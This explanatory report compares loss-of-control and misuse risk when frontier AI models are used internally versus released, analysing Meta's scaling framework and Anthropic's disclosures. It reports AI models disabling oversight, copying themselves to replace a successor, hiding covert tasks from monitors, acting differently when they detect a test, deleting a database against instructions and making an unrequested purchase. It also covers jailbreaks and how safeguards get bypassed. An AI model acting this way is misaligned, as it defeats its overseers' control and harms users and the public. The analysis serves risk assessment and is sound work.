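# Loss-of-control risk when frontier AI models are used inside the developer and when they are released

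## What internal deployment, release, loss of control and misuse mean

In the literature on AI risk, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system with large real-world effects, and cannot feasibly regain that ability. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into a hospital's network or making a biological weapon. Both dangers mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a small number of companies develop.

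Frontier AI developers use a new model themselves before most outsiders can. Internal deployment is the use of a model only by its developer's staff and systems, including for AI research. External deployment is any access for people outside the developer, from a few vetted partners to the public. In the second version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, Meta says that catastrophic misuse is more likely once outsiders can use a model, but that loss of control may be about as likely when only staff use it. Examining that view requires distinguishing internal from external deployment, and harm that starts with the model from harm that starts with a person.

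### Types of deployment

Meta sorts deployment into five types, running roughly from the narrowest access to the widest:

- Internal deployment: only Meta's personnel can use the model.
- Limited deployment: a small set of vetted outside parties receives a final version.
- Controlled deployment: a small percentage of a product's users get the model before everyone else, as in an A/B test, where a company tries out a change on part of its audience.
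- Closed release: the model is widely available in Meta's products, but the company keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.
- Open release: Meta publishes the weights, so that anyone can download the model, run it and retrain it. The more common name is open-weight release.

The last four are all external deployment. Other developers also sell closed access through an interface that takes requests from customers' own software, and they too keep the weights private.

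Meta uses "development" to mean training a model, fine-tuning it (training it further for particular purposes) and evaluating it before deployment or release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) similarly distinguish development, when people are still building a tool, from internal deployment, when the system is already performing tasks and generating value inside the organisation. A model that writes code for the company's engineers is therefore deployed, even if it hasn't been released to customers. Meta also recognises that development can carry risk. A model reaches the highest of the company's three risk thresholds if continued development alone could substantially contribute to one of its catastrophe scenarios.

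### Harm that starts with a person, harm that starts with the model

Risk analysts use threat models, which describe paths from a model's abilities and setting to a specific harm. A misuse path begins with someone who wants to do damage, and the analyst asks how much uplift the model gives, meaning how much more harm that person could cause with it than without it. A loss-of-control path usually begins with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend, and the harm can occur without anyone wanting it.

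Loss of control does not strictly require misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also allow for "pure malfunctions", faults unrelated to a model's aims. They expect such faults to occur occasionally even if researchers solve alignment.

Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could turn an internal system towards harmful goals, either on purpose or accidentally by writing a bad prompt. Only the deliberate case is misuse. The accidental one counts as loss of control if no one can then control the system, and otherwise as an ordinary workplace error made with an unusually powerful tool.

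### Degrees of loss of control

The definition of loss of control at the start of this section follows Meta's. It applies only when a system has the potential for significant real-world impact and people cannot regain the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut it down. A chatbot that ignores an instruction falls well short of this definition.

Other definitions use different thresholds. Stix and colleagues compared two that came out of wide consultation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about recovery. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds that there must be no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent once wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change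 nothing. Read literally, the European wording covers that event, but the Safety Report's does not, because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues sort such cases into three degrees. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to stop, such as the deleted database, or a purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without consent when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one of their scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, work at hospitals and ports slows drastically, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists removal. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, with human extinction as the main example.

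The degrees come from a literature review. Out of 130 works the researchers extracted 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They placed each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), using money as the measure of both:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

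On the scale, damage of $550 trillion gets the top score of 100. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. This is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached that amount. Of the 12 scenarios, eight fell into the bounded range and four were extinction scenarios.

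These numbers are less well supported than they look. The researchers had no separate data on persistence, so they entered the same dollar estimate on both axes, and the chart does not separate a brief, ruinous episode from a long, less costly one. The least costly scenario they plotted cost around $30 billion, about twenty times the lower boundary of $1.4 billion, so the scenarios would fit a boundary of $10 billion equally well.

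Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control. They argue that the European Code should not either, since it lists loss of control among "systemic" risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. Meta's definition also excludes deviation, and it clearly includes the strict degree. Bounded cases are harder to classify under it. If recovery is possible but would require shutting down servers that hospitals depend on, people could reasonably disagree about whether it is feasible. Usage has since loosened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), another Apollo Research report, applies the term "bounded" to real incidents of 2026 and defines it by an event's potential effect on homeland security, without a dollar figure.

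### How use inside a developer differs

The version of a model that a company uses internally may have fewer safeguards than the version it releases. Before external deployment, developers usually add safeguards, which are measures to reduce risk, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting how customers may use it. According to Kwon and Casper, companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, because unrestricted models are more useful for research. Anthropic confirms in its *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview that a helpful-only version without safeguards existed during training, and that staff used it in some of the risk evaluations.

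Internal deployment and release also differ in a model's access and permissions, meaning the tools, data, computers and authority it has. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers. Kwon and Casper describe internal research systems that may read the company's private code, write experimental code and launch training runs. Staff may be able to change a system's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, while customers work through a metered and logged interface. Internal systems can also call on one another with little human oversight, and one agent (a model that carries out tasks by taking actions on its own) can decide which others to use.

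Much of Apollo Research's first description of this pattern was conjecture. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) conceded in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that there was no public evidence about what internal systems could access, and reasoned from what a model would need to do research. The companies have since disclosed much more. According to figures compiled by Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and by November Claude had written more than 90% of the code that went into the company's codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Agents also do most of the first-pass checking of other agents' work.

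So "internal" use covers more than a few scientists typing questions into a prototype. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, lists possible user groups ranging from the whole company, including contractors, to the chief executive alone. It also includes AI systems, conceivably as the only users.

### Why the strongest models run inside first

Part of the reason is that a company has to test and revise a model before selling it. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, puts this stage at weeks or months. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its public release.

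They also see commercial motives for keeping a model internal longer than testing requires. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers, so a model that can do some of their work may be worth more used internally than sold. And a company that believes the first to reach human-level AI will capture most of the profits has reason not to give rivals access to its best model. This second motive was a prediction about company behaviour, and long internal use alone does not confirm it, since a cautious company would also delay release.

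Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented case. Early signs in training suggested very strong general abilities, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Internal use began on 24 February 2026 with an early version. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not make it generally available. A small number of partner organisations that maintain important software received access for defensive security work only. This comes closest to what Meta calls a limited deployment.

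Anthropic delayed internal use of Claude Mythos Preview by a day because it worried about what the model might do by itself, and withheld it from the public because it worried about what attackers might do with it. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic as saying that it used the model broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models, because it had proved so reliable.

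### Four combinations and three borderline cases

Crossing the place of use with the origin of the harm gives four combinations.

| | Loss of control (starts with the model) | Misuse (starts with a person) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | A misaligned research agent trains its successors to share its aims, and staff can no longer correct them. | An employee changes an in-house model's instructions so that it helps with a private fraud. |
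| External deployment | An agent that runs a customer's infrastructure locks out the administrators, and nobody can feasibly remove it. | A small group with modest skills uses a released model to make a known chemical weapon. |

The research agent example shortens a path that Pistillo and colleagues describe, and the chemical weapon example comes from Meta's threat scenarios. Internal misuse gets the least attention of the four, although Stix and colleagues outline several forms of it. In one, an employee alters the training data for the next generation of models to give them a hidden loyalty.

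Some situations, such as safety testing, do not fit the table. Meta's definitions treat evaluation before deployment as part of development, so a model being tested is not deployed, internally or externally. But it may be running as an agent with tools and a network connection, and Meta says self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to computers its developer does not control, could happen "during evaluation or deployment".

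Stolen weights are also hard to classify. The developer has released nothing, but the thieves can run and retrain the model much as they could after an open-weight release. Stix and colleagues classify theft by foreign states, terrorists or competitors as misuse connected with internal deployment. This correctly reflects where the weights were, but is less helpful for identifying where the harm would occur. If the model copies its own weights out, the harm also originates with the model rather than with a thief.

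Definitions differ on how to classify a model that outside testers can use. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to evaluate risks that included cyberattacks and loss of control. In the ordinary sense this is external deployment, because people outside the developer have access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al.), however, counts outside testers among the privileged users of an internal system. Under Meta's definitions, this access could be a limited deployment if the testers receive the final version, or part of development if they are evaluating an earlier one.

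## Meta's claim that loss of control is about as likely under any deployment

In one sentence in section 3.4 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta says that misuse is more likely once outsiders have access, but that loss-of-control risks "may occur with similar probability with any type of deployment ...". It gives no estimate or calculation to support the second claim, so readers have to infer its reasons from the rest of the framework, mainly from how it defines and tests for loss of control.

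The claim was new in April 2026. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks, and Meta described loss of control as a new section when it announced the update. The update also allows models in the top two risk tiers to go ahead if safeguards reduce the risk enough. In 2025, Meta's response was "Stop" for the top tier and "Do not release" for the tier below. But a model now reaches those tiers more easily, because it only has to contribute substantially to a catastrophe scenario, whereas before it had to "uniquely" enable one. Meta does not appear to have published a later version by early December 2026. It has promised an update at least every twelve months.

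### The two means of control that Meta tracks

Meta looks at the measures that keep people in control rather than trying to list the disasters that a loss of control could cause, many of which it considers unforeseeable. Its threat modelling suggested that many different paths to loss of control involve the failure of the same few measures. Meta concentrates on two of them, evaluating a model before deployment and monitoring it in operation, and names two threat scenarios for each.

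- Evaluation fails because AI development speeds up so much that new abilities appear faster than the organisation can test for them.
- Evaluation fails because a model's performance in tests consistently does not predict its behaviour in use.
- Monitoring fails because the model disables or corrupts the monitors.
- Monitoring fails because the model adapts its behaviour so that the monitors miss what it is doing.

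None of the loss-of-control scenarios in Meta's framework includes a hostile person, whereas every chemical and biological scenario begins with a group of people seeking a weapon. None includes customers either, which is consistent with the claim that release makes little difference. But the scenario in which development moves faster than testing takes place largely inside a developer, so Meta's list leans somewhat towards internal use.

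Meta tests whether a means of control could fail, and then assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow once a system stops performing as intended. The method does not consider what the system could reach in the meantime, which matters when comparing deployments. A model that evades its monitors in a chat product without tools counts as the same kind of failure as one that evades them while running experiments on the company's servers, although the second has access to far more resources.

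Meta names two further means of control that it considers too poorly understood to assess formally. One is people's capacity to oversee AI, which could erode as an organisation grows dependent on AI systems and its staff lose the skills to check them. The other is containment, which fails if a model copies its weights to outside systems or acquires money and computing power. Containment bears directly on Meta's claim because a developer gives it up by releasing a model's weights openly.

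### How the assessment works

Meta's assessment has two stages. At the capability checkpoint, testers look for the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to one of the four scenarios. They check whether it can consistently and independently complete software tasks that would take a human professional two hours or more. They also check whether it can deliberately score differently on selected safety benchmarks when a test is designed to bring this out, and whether it can pursue a side task that conflicts with its main task without doing either much worse. Meta rates a model with none of these abilities "moderate or lower" and requires no specific safeguards against loss of control.

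A model that passes any checkpoint goes on to enhanced evaluations, which use harder and more realistic tasks. Testers ask whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer improving AI at Meta, or whether AI progress is accelerating well beyond its historical rate. Meta would see such an acceleration if, within 18 months, a model saturated at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, each within six months of the benchmark's release. Testers also examine whether the model can recognise tests and monitors and get around them undetected. As a precaution, Meta treats the model as meeting this criterion unless testers can rule the ability out with reasonable confidence.

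A model may not use an ability it has, so Meta also measures propensities, meaning what the model tends to do. It gives two example thresholds for models that have reached the checkpoints. They must score at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest when pressured to contradict what it believes. They may also take harmful actions in at most 50% of cases on Agentic Misalignment, which casts the model as an agent that could do harm to reach its goal or avoid being replaced.

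If the enhanced evaluations suggest that a model could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, Meta does more threat modelling and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It then rates the model "high" or "critical". A model is "high" if deploying it could contribute substantially to a scenario. The "critical" tier also covers contributions during continued development, such as training or building software around the model. Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". It also promises to control the weights more tightly, as far as this is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

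The critical tier makes sense if harm can occur before release, because a check only at release would come too late to prevent that harm. This is true even if the risk is smaller before release than after.

### Results for Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1

Meta has applied this method to several models in its Muse Spark family. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) covers the original model, which powered the Meta AI assistant. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers a successor that outside developers can also use, with tools, through an API. Meta rated both models "moderate or lower" for loss of control.

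| Test | Meta's threshold | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks that take a person over an hour | about 50% | 42.9% | 57% (24 of 42) |
| Research tasks on which the model beat the best human result | none given | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Ordinary and hidden task both completed, no monitor | 60% | 36.2% | 45.2% |
| Ordinary and hidden task both completed, monitor reads the model's reasoning | 60% | under 2% | 6.8% |
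| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | at least 40% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | at most 50% | 47.7% | 1.1% |

The original Muse Spark got its rating mainly because its capabilities were limited. In a set of machine-learning competitions, it won a medal in 15.8% of attempts, below Meta's threshold of 60%, and it usually submitted its work after about four of the 24 hours allowed. Muse Spark 1.1 narrowly passed the software checkpoint, so Meta ran enhanced evaluations and concluded that the model still could not reliably carry out key research tasks over a sustained period.

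The hidden-task results come from SHADE-Arena, a set of 26 challenges in which a model has an ordinary job and a covert one and knows that a monitor is watching. Muse Spark completed both jobs 8.8% of the time when the monitor saw only its actions and answers, and less than 2% of the time when the monitor could also read the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Muse Spark 1.1 completed both 6.8% of the time against a monitor that could read its reasoning, more than triple Muse Spark's rate under the same condition. All these rates are far below Meta's 60% threshold, but that threshold is generous, since a model that got away with half of its covert jobs would still count as effectively constrained.

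Meta's propensity thresholds are also weak. Muse Spark took harmful actions in nearly half of its Agentic Misalignment runs and still passed. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took them in 51.4% of runs and would have failed. All four models passed the 40% threshold on MASK.

The fall to 1.1% in the newer model is hard to interpret because Muse Spark 1.1 remarked in about 79% of the Agentic Misalignment runs that it seemed to be in a test, and it behaved significantly differently in those runs. Meta reports a harmful-action rate of about 4% "even when aware", which is inconsistent with the overall 1.1% because the aware runs alone would bring the total above 3%. The figures are consistent if the 4% refers to the unaware runs. On either reading, the newer model behaved much better than the original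 in this test.

Apollo Research tested the original Muse Spark for Meta and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model. Some scenarios gave the model a strong goal and let it discover that its developers wanted something else and planned to replace it. In these scenarios, Muse Spark attempted to disable oversight "at significant rates", and it often copied itself to another server and replaced its successor. Meta did not use the copying results in its risk rating because it considers the test methods too immature, and the scenarios were simple and lacked realistic monitoring. Meta also concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make a whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

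None of these results compares internal use with release. Meta's testers assessed the risk of monitor evasion without accounting for Meta's existing monitoring. In July they treated the API as the upper bound for added risk across Meta's products, but that bound doesn't cover staff use, which Meta plans to assess in a separate internal-use risk report.

Meta's descriptions of the Agentic Misalignment test count against this claim. In April, Meta called the test "forward-facing" because the Meta AI assistant did not yet have agentic abilities. In July, it called the same test directly relevant because the API let the model use tools. So Meta accepts that a model's bad tendencies matter more in some settings than in others.

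### What the argument supports

Meta does not set out an argument for its claim, but the framework suggests one with three premises:

1. Loss of control does not need an ill-meaning user.
2. The same model runs in every setting, with the same abilities and tendencies.
3. The same means of control, evaluation and monitoring, can fail in every setting.

People could draw three conclusions from these premises. The weakest is that a developer could lose control of a model it never released. A stronger one, which Meta states, is that loss of control is about as likely whether a model is released or used only inside the developer. The strongest is that internal use is worse, either because loss of control is more likely there or because it would do more damage.

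The premises support the conclusion that loss of control does not require release. If the danger comes from the model, and the model is already running inside the company under controls that can fail, then the danger exists before release. A company that runs its safety checks only at release would leave that earlier period uncovered. But the conclusion would still hold if internal use carried a hundredth of the risk of release, so it does not show that the two risks are about equal.

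The premises show only that control can fail in each setting, which does not make failure about equally likely in all of them. The probability depends on how much people use the model, how often it attempts something dangerous, and how often an attempt succeeds, all of which vary with the setting. Muse Spark's covert success rate fell by more than three quarters when the monitor could read its reasoning, although the model and the tasks stayed the same. Tools, permissions and the speed of human response could plausibly have equally large effects.

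The premises also need some qualification. Kwon and Casper note that companies often run helpful-only versions internally, so the model staff use may differ from the one customers get. Meta's sentence also covers "any type of deployment", which includes open-weight releases, after which Meta has no monitoring that could fail.

Meta writes that the risks "may" occur with similar probability, and it describes threat modelling for loss of control as nascent, so perhaps it means only that nobody has good grounds for ranking the settings. That would be a reasonable position and a sensible reason to take precautions in all of them, but it would not be evidence that the risks are about equal.

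In two cases, loss of control would be about equally likely in every setting. If a model is too weak to escape control anywhere, the probability is close to zero. Meta's ratings for the two Muse Spark models rest largely on this kind of weakness. If a model could defeat any controls it met and often tried to, loss of control would be close to certain. The setting matters most between these extremes, when a model is capable enough to succeed sometimes but good controls can still stop it.

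### An invented example

Some simple arithmetic shows what a similar probability requires. The expected number of successful attempts to escape control is:

expected successes = sessions × attempts per session × successes per attempt

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose a developer's staff and systems run a model in 1 million sessions, and outsiders run it in 1 billion. In both settings, the model attempts something dangerous in one session per million. One attempt in 100 succeeds internally, where the model has broad access, compared with one in 100,000 externally, where it has few permissions.

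| | Sessions | Expected attempts | Success per attempt | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| External | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Internal, success rate ten times higher | 1 million | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

The first two rows have the same total of 0.01 expected successes, or roughly a 1% chance of at least one success. The totals are equal because the success rate per session is a thousand times higher internally, but there are a thousand times as many external sessions. Meta does not specify whether it means the probability per session or over a model's whole period of use. In this example, its claim is true only over the whole period.

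The balance is also sensitive to the internal success rate. If internal attempts succeed one time in ten, the internal total rises to 0.1, ten times the external one. If they succeed one time in 1,000, it falls to a tenth of the external total. The two totals stay within a factor of three of each other only if internal attempts succeed between about 330 and 3,000 times as often as external ones. Meta has published no estimate of either success rate, the number of sessions, or how often its models make such attempts in real use.

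Even when the totals are equal, the two cases can differ in how much warning people get. The external case involves about 1,000 attempts, nearly all of them failures. People could learn from any they noticed and correct the model before one succeeded. The internal case involves about one attempt, so the developer might get no warning. But a developer can watch a million sessions more closely than a billion, so it is more likely to notice the one attempt that does occur.

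The calculation counts successes but leaves out how bad each one would be. Expected harm is the expected number of successes multiplied by the average damage from each. If an internal success did 100 times as much damage as an external one, internal use would carry 100 times the expected harm even if the probabilities were equal. Release could instead carry more expected harm if a model that escaped control in the outside world were harder to contain than one still on its developer's servers. Meta's sentence concerns only probability, so it could be correct even if internal use were much more dangerous than release, or much less.

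## How misuse risk depends on who can get the model

Meta also claims that catastrophic misuse is more likely once outsiders can use a model. This half of its claim has the clearer basis, because a company's staff probably includes far fewer people who want to do harm than the general public does. But how much more likely misuse becomes depends on how the developer releases the model, and some kinds of misuse can happen without a release.

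### The steps from intent to harm

A misuse threat model describes the steps that must all happen for an AI model to contribute to an attack. A person must intend harm, gain access to the model, get past its safeguards, receive uplift from it, and then overcome any remaining practical obstacles.

People who intend harm do use released models. Anthropic (2026) described operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse. WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, including by asking for help making a virus more harmful. All but one of the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more powerful Fable and Mythos-class models. This is consistent with misuse depending on access, since Anthropic gave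 Mythos Preview only to selected partners, although the newer models were also available for less of the period. Anthropic could describe only the misuse it noticed, so the cases do not show how common misuse is.

The uplift a model gives someone depends on what they could have done without it. A model that explains graduate-level science clearly could help a beginner a lot but an expert hardly at all. Meta counts an outcome in its framework only if nobody could bring it about at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. It also separates its chemical and biological scenarios by the attackers' skill. Some involve small cells with low or moderate skill who seek known weapons, and others involve well-resourced experts who seek more destructive or entirely new ones.

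The obstacles an attacker still faces after getting a model can matter more than the model itself. Meta and Anthropic both leave nuclear weapons out of their main assessments because the hard part is getting the materials, which a model cannot supply. Meta may also consider an attacker's money, computing power and access to laboratories.

| Link | Internal use | Closed release | Open-weight release |
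|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Few people, whom the developer has vetted and can identify | Possibly millions of users, a few of them ill-meaning | Anyone, usually unknown to the developer |
| Access | Often broad, sometimes including the weights | Through an interface that the developer can shut off | Complete and permanent |
| Safeguards | Often weaker refusals, but logs, access limits and colleagues | Refusals, classifiers that block harmful exchanges, account bans | Refusals trained into the model, which users can remove |
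| Uplift | From the newest and strongest model | From the released model, reduced by its safeguards | From the released model, plus anything that retraining adds |
| Practical obstacles | Materials, skill, time | Materials, skill, time | Materials, skill, time, and computers to run the model |

### An invented example of misuse

The chain can be written as a multiplication:

expected attacks = ill-meaning users × chance that safeguards fail × added chance of success

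The last factor covers both uplift and the practical obstacles. Suppose it is 1 in 10,000, meaning that of 10,000 malicious people who got the model's full help, one would carry out an attack that would have failed without it. This number and all the others below are invented.

| | Ill-meaning users | Safeguards fail | Added chance of success | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed release with good safeguards | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 |
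| Same users, no working safeguards | 1,000 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| One insider with full access | 1 | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |

Removing the safeguards makes an attack a hundred times more likely, even with the same model and users. The case without safeguards approximates an open-weight release, but a real release would change the other factors too. More malicious people might use the model, since the developer cannot ban them. Developers may also openly release a weaker model than the one they sell. If the open model gave a tenth of the uplift, the total would fall to 0.01, still ten times the figure for the closed release.

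The insider adds little risk here because there is only one, but that person is as dangerous as 100 ill-meaning customers who face good safeguards. An insider with relevant training and a laboratory might also be more likely to succeed than a typical customer. If the model raised that insider's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, the insider would add as much risk as the entire closed release. An increase of 1 in 10 would match the risk in the case without safeguards. Release therefore accounts for most of the misuse risk when many people could do the damage, and for a smaller share when only a few experts could.

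The 1% could also describe two different kinds of safeguard failure. Each attacker might separately have a 1% chance of getting through, or everybody might be able to get through 1% of the time because somebody has published a working method. Both give 0.001 expected attacks, but in the second case successful attackers would tend to appear together, and the developer would have to notice the method and block it quickly.

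### Why open weights call for stronger imagined attackers

Meta tests its safeguards against the attackers it expects in each setting. For a closed deployment, it considers people who access the model through an interface and use the best known ways of drawing out its abilities, including jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). For an open-weight release, or a closed model that customers can fine-tune, it also considers people who can change the model's behaviour through further training.

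A developer has more control over misuse when the model runs on its own computers. It can check customers' inputs and the model's outputs, refuse requests, close accounts, and change its filters after discovering a jailbreak. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on other computers without any separate filters. The model will still have been trained to refuse some requests, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals. When Anthropic lets some customers fine-tune its closed models, it filters their training data and checks whether the resulting model still refuses harmful requests, but nobody can impose those checks on a downloaded copy.

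Retraining can also make a model better at a dangerous task, so an open-weight assessment has to cover what the model could be trained to do after release as well as what it can already do. Meta therefore plans to train a model further in the relevant field before releasing its weights, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall open-weight models. A company can take down its download page, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or make their owners install a safer version. The assessment before an open release therefore has to remain valid for years, even if people later find better ways to retrain the model or build better tools around it. With a closed model, the company can fix a weakness for all its users at once or withdraw the model.

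For cybersecurity, Meta rates the risk separately for each deployment scenario. It tests the base model for internal use, adds tools and supporting software for its apps and API, and also adds retraining for open weights. The same model could therefore be acceptable in an app but too dangerous to release as open weights. This approach is sensible for outsiders, but it probably underestimates the risk from insiders. Staff can also give a model tools and retrain it, so a malicious employee may have the same technical options as someone who downloaded the weights.

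### How well closed safeguards hold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) separates two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain a known weapon. In the other, groups with moderate resources, such as teams with expert backing, use a model to create a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic rated the risk from its models "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and "low", with substantial uncertainty, for new ones.

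Anthropic's rating for known weapons relied on safeguards, because the company could not rule out that its stronger models gave significant help. Its rating for new weapons relied on its judgement that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was not capable enough. A safeguard failure or a theft of the weights would therefore have undermined the rating for known weapons much more directly.

Anthropic's evidence on uplift came partly from a trial with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. The trial shows that the model improved people's plans, but not how often an improved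 plan would lead to a successful attack, which is the number needed for the multiplication above. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty, noting that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters and that a real project would take months.

Anthropic expects that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to complete such a project, so a jailbreak that works briefly or makes the answers worse would be of limited use. It worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions and leave the model's abilities intact. To find them, it pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than 100 take part each month. Anthropic had earlier predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none that had become public since May 2025, although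 it had taken longer than it hoped to fix those that its own testers found.

Software has since made this search much faster. In October 2026 Anthropic compared an automated system with the best human submissions to its bounty programme, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the humans in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounty programme took weeks or months. A developer that finds weaknesses this quickly can fix them sooner, but attackers with similar tools could also find them sooner. Anthropic at least has the chance to respond if the model is closed.

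Closed access also varies between customers. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers after checking that they have a legitimate need. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, a few hundred other users had them, and people with US security clearances could use an unfiltered version on isolated government networks. An exempt user who meant harm would resemble the insider in the example, despite working elsewhere. Anthropic considers an attack through an exempt account unlikely because of its vetting and monitoring, but it expects to grant more exemptions over time.

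The demand for exemptions may grow as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company diverted requests on subjects such as virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5, which also made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic planned to give trusted researchers access to the stronger abilities. Such a scheme reduces the number of malicious users without denying the model to everyone, but it depends on how well the company can distinguish them from legitimate users.

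That same month, Anthropic disclosed a serious gap in its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the gap had lasted eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low".

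The risk depends on how many contractors meant harm and what they asked for, rather than on the number of chats. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers. Even without the classifiers, a model may refuse dangerous requests because of its training, although Anthropic had written in February that publicly known jailbreaks get past the refusals of most models. The gap matters most as evidence about the middle factor in the multiplication, because Anthropic had based its February rating on safeguards that were not running for one large group of users.

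A company may treat contractors as part of its internal workforce even though it may know less about them than about its employees. A safeguard that applies only to public products would not cover them.

### From a closed Muse Spark to an open one

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* shows how much a model's risk rating can depend on safeguards. In April 2026, Meta could not rule out that a public version of Muse Spark without safeguards would contribute materially to its chemical and biological scenarios, so it rated the model "high". With safeguards in place, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released Muse Spark in its Meta AI assistant. In July, Meta also could not rule out "high" cybersecurity risk for Muse Spark 1.1, and again concluded that safeguards reduced the risk enough.

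The deployed assistant refused 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test of dangerous biological questions, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. Meta's example standard requires safe responses to at least 80% of ordinary requests and at least 40% of requests under each of a set of typical attacks. The second threshold is low, since a system could give unsafe answers to 60% of the attacked questions and still pass. In a broader test of forbidden requests, automated attackers that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Opus 4.6.

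In addition to refusals, Meta set up ways to detect persistent malicious use and to monitor the long-term behaviour of people who might be planning an attack. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta, or a company that cooperates with it, runs the model.

Meta nevertheless wanted to publish weights. When Muse Spark launched as a closed model in April, Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to open later versions. In August Meta openly released Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). By September it had released a newer version, 1.3, but had not decided whether to publish that version's weights, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Meta published the weights of version 1.2 on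 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open.

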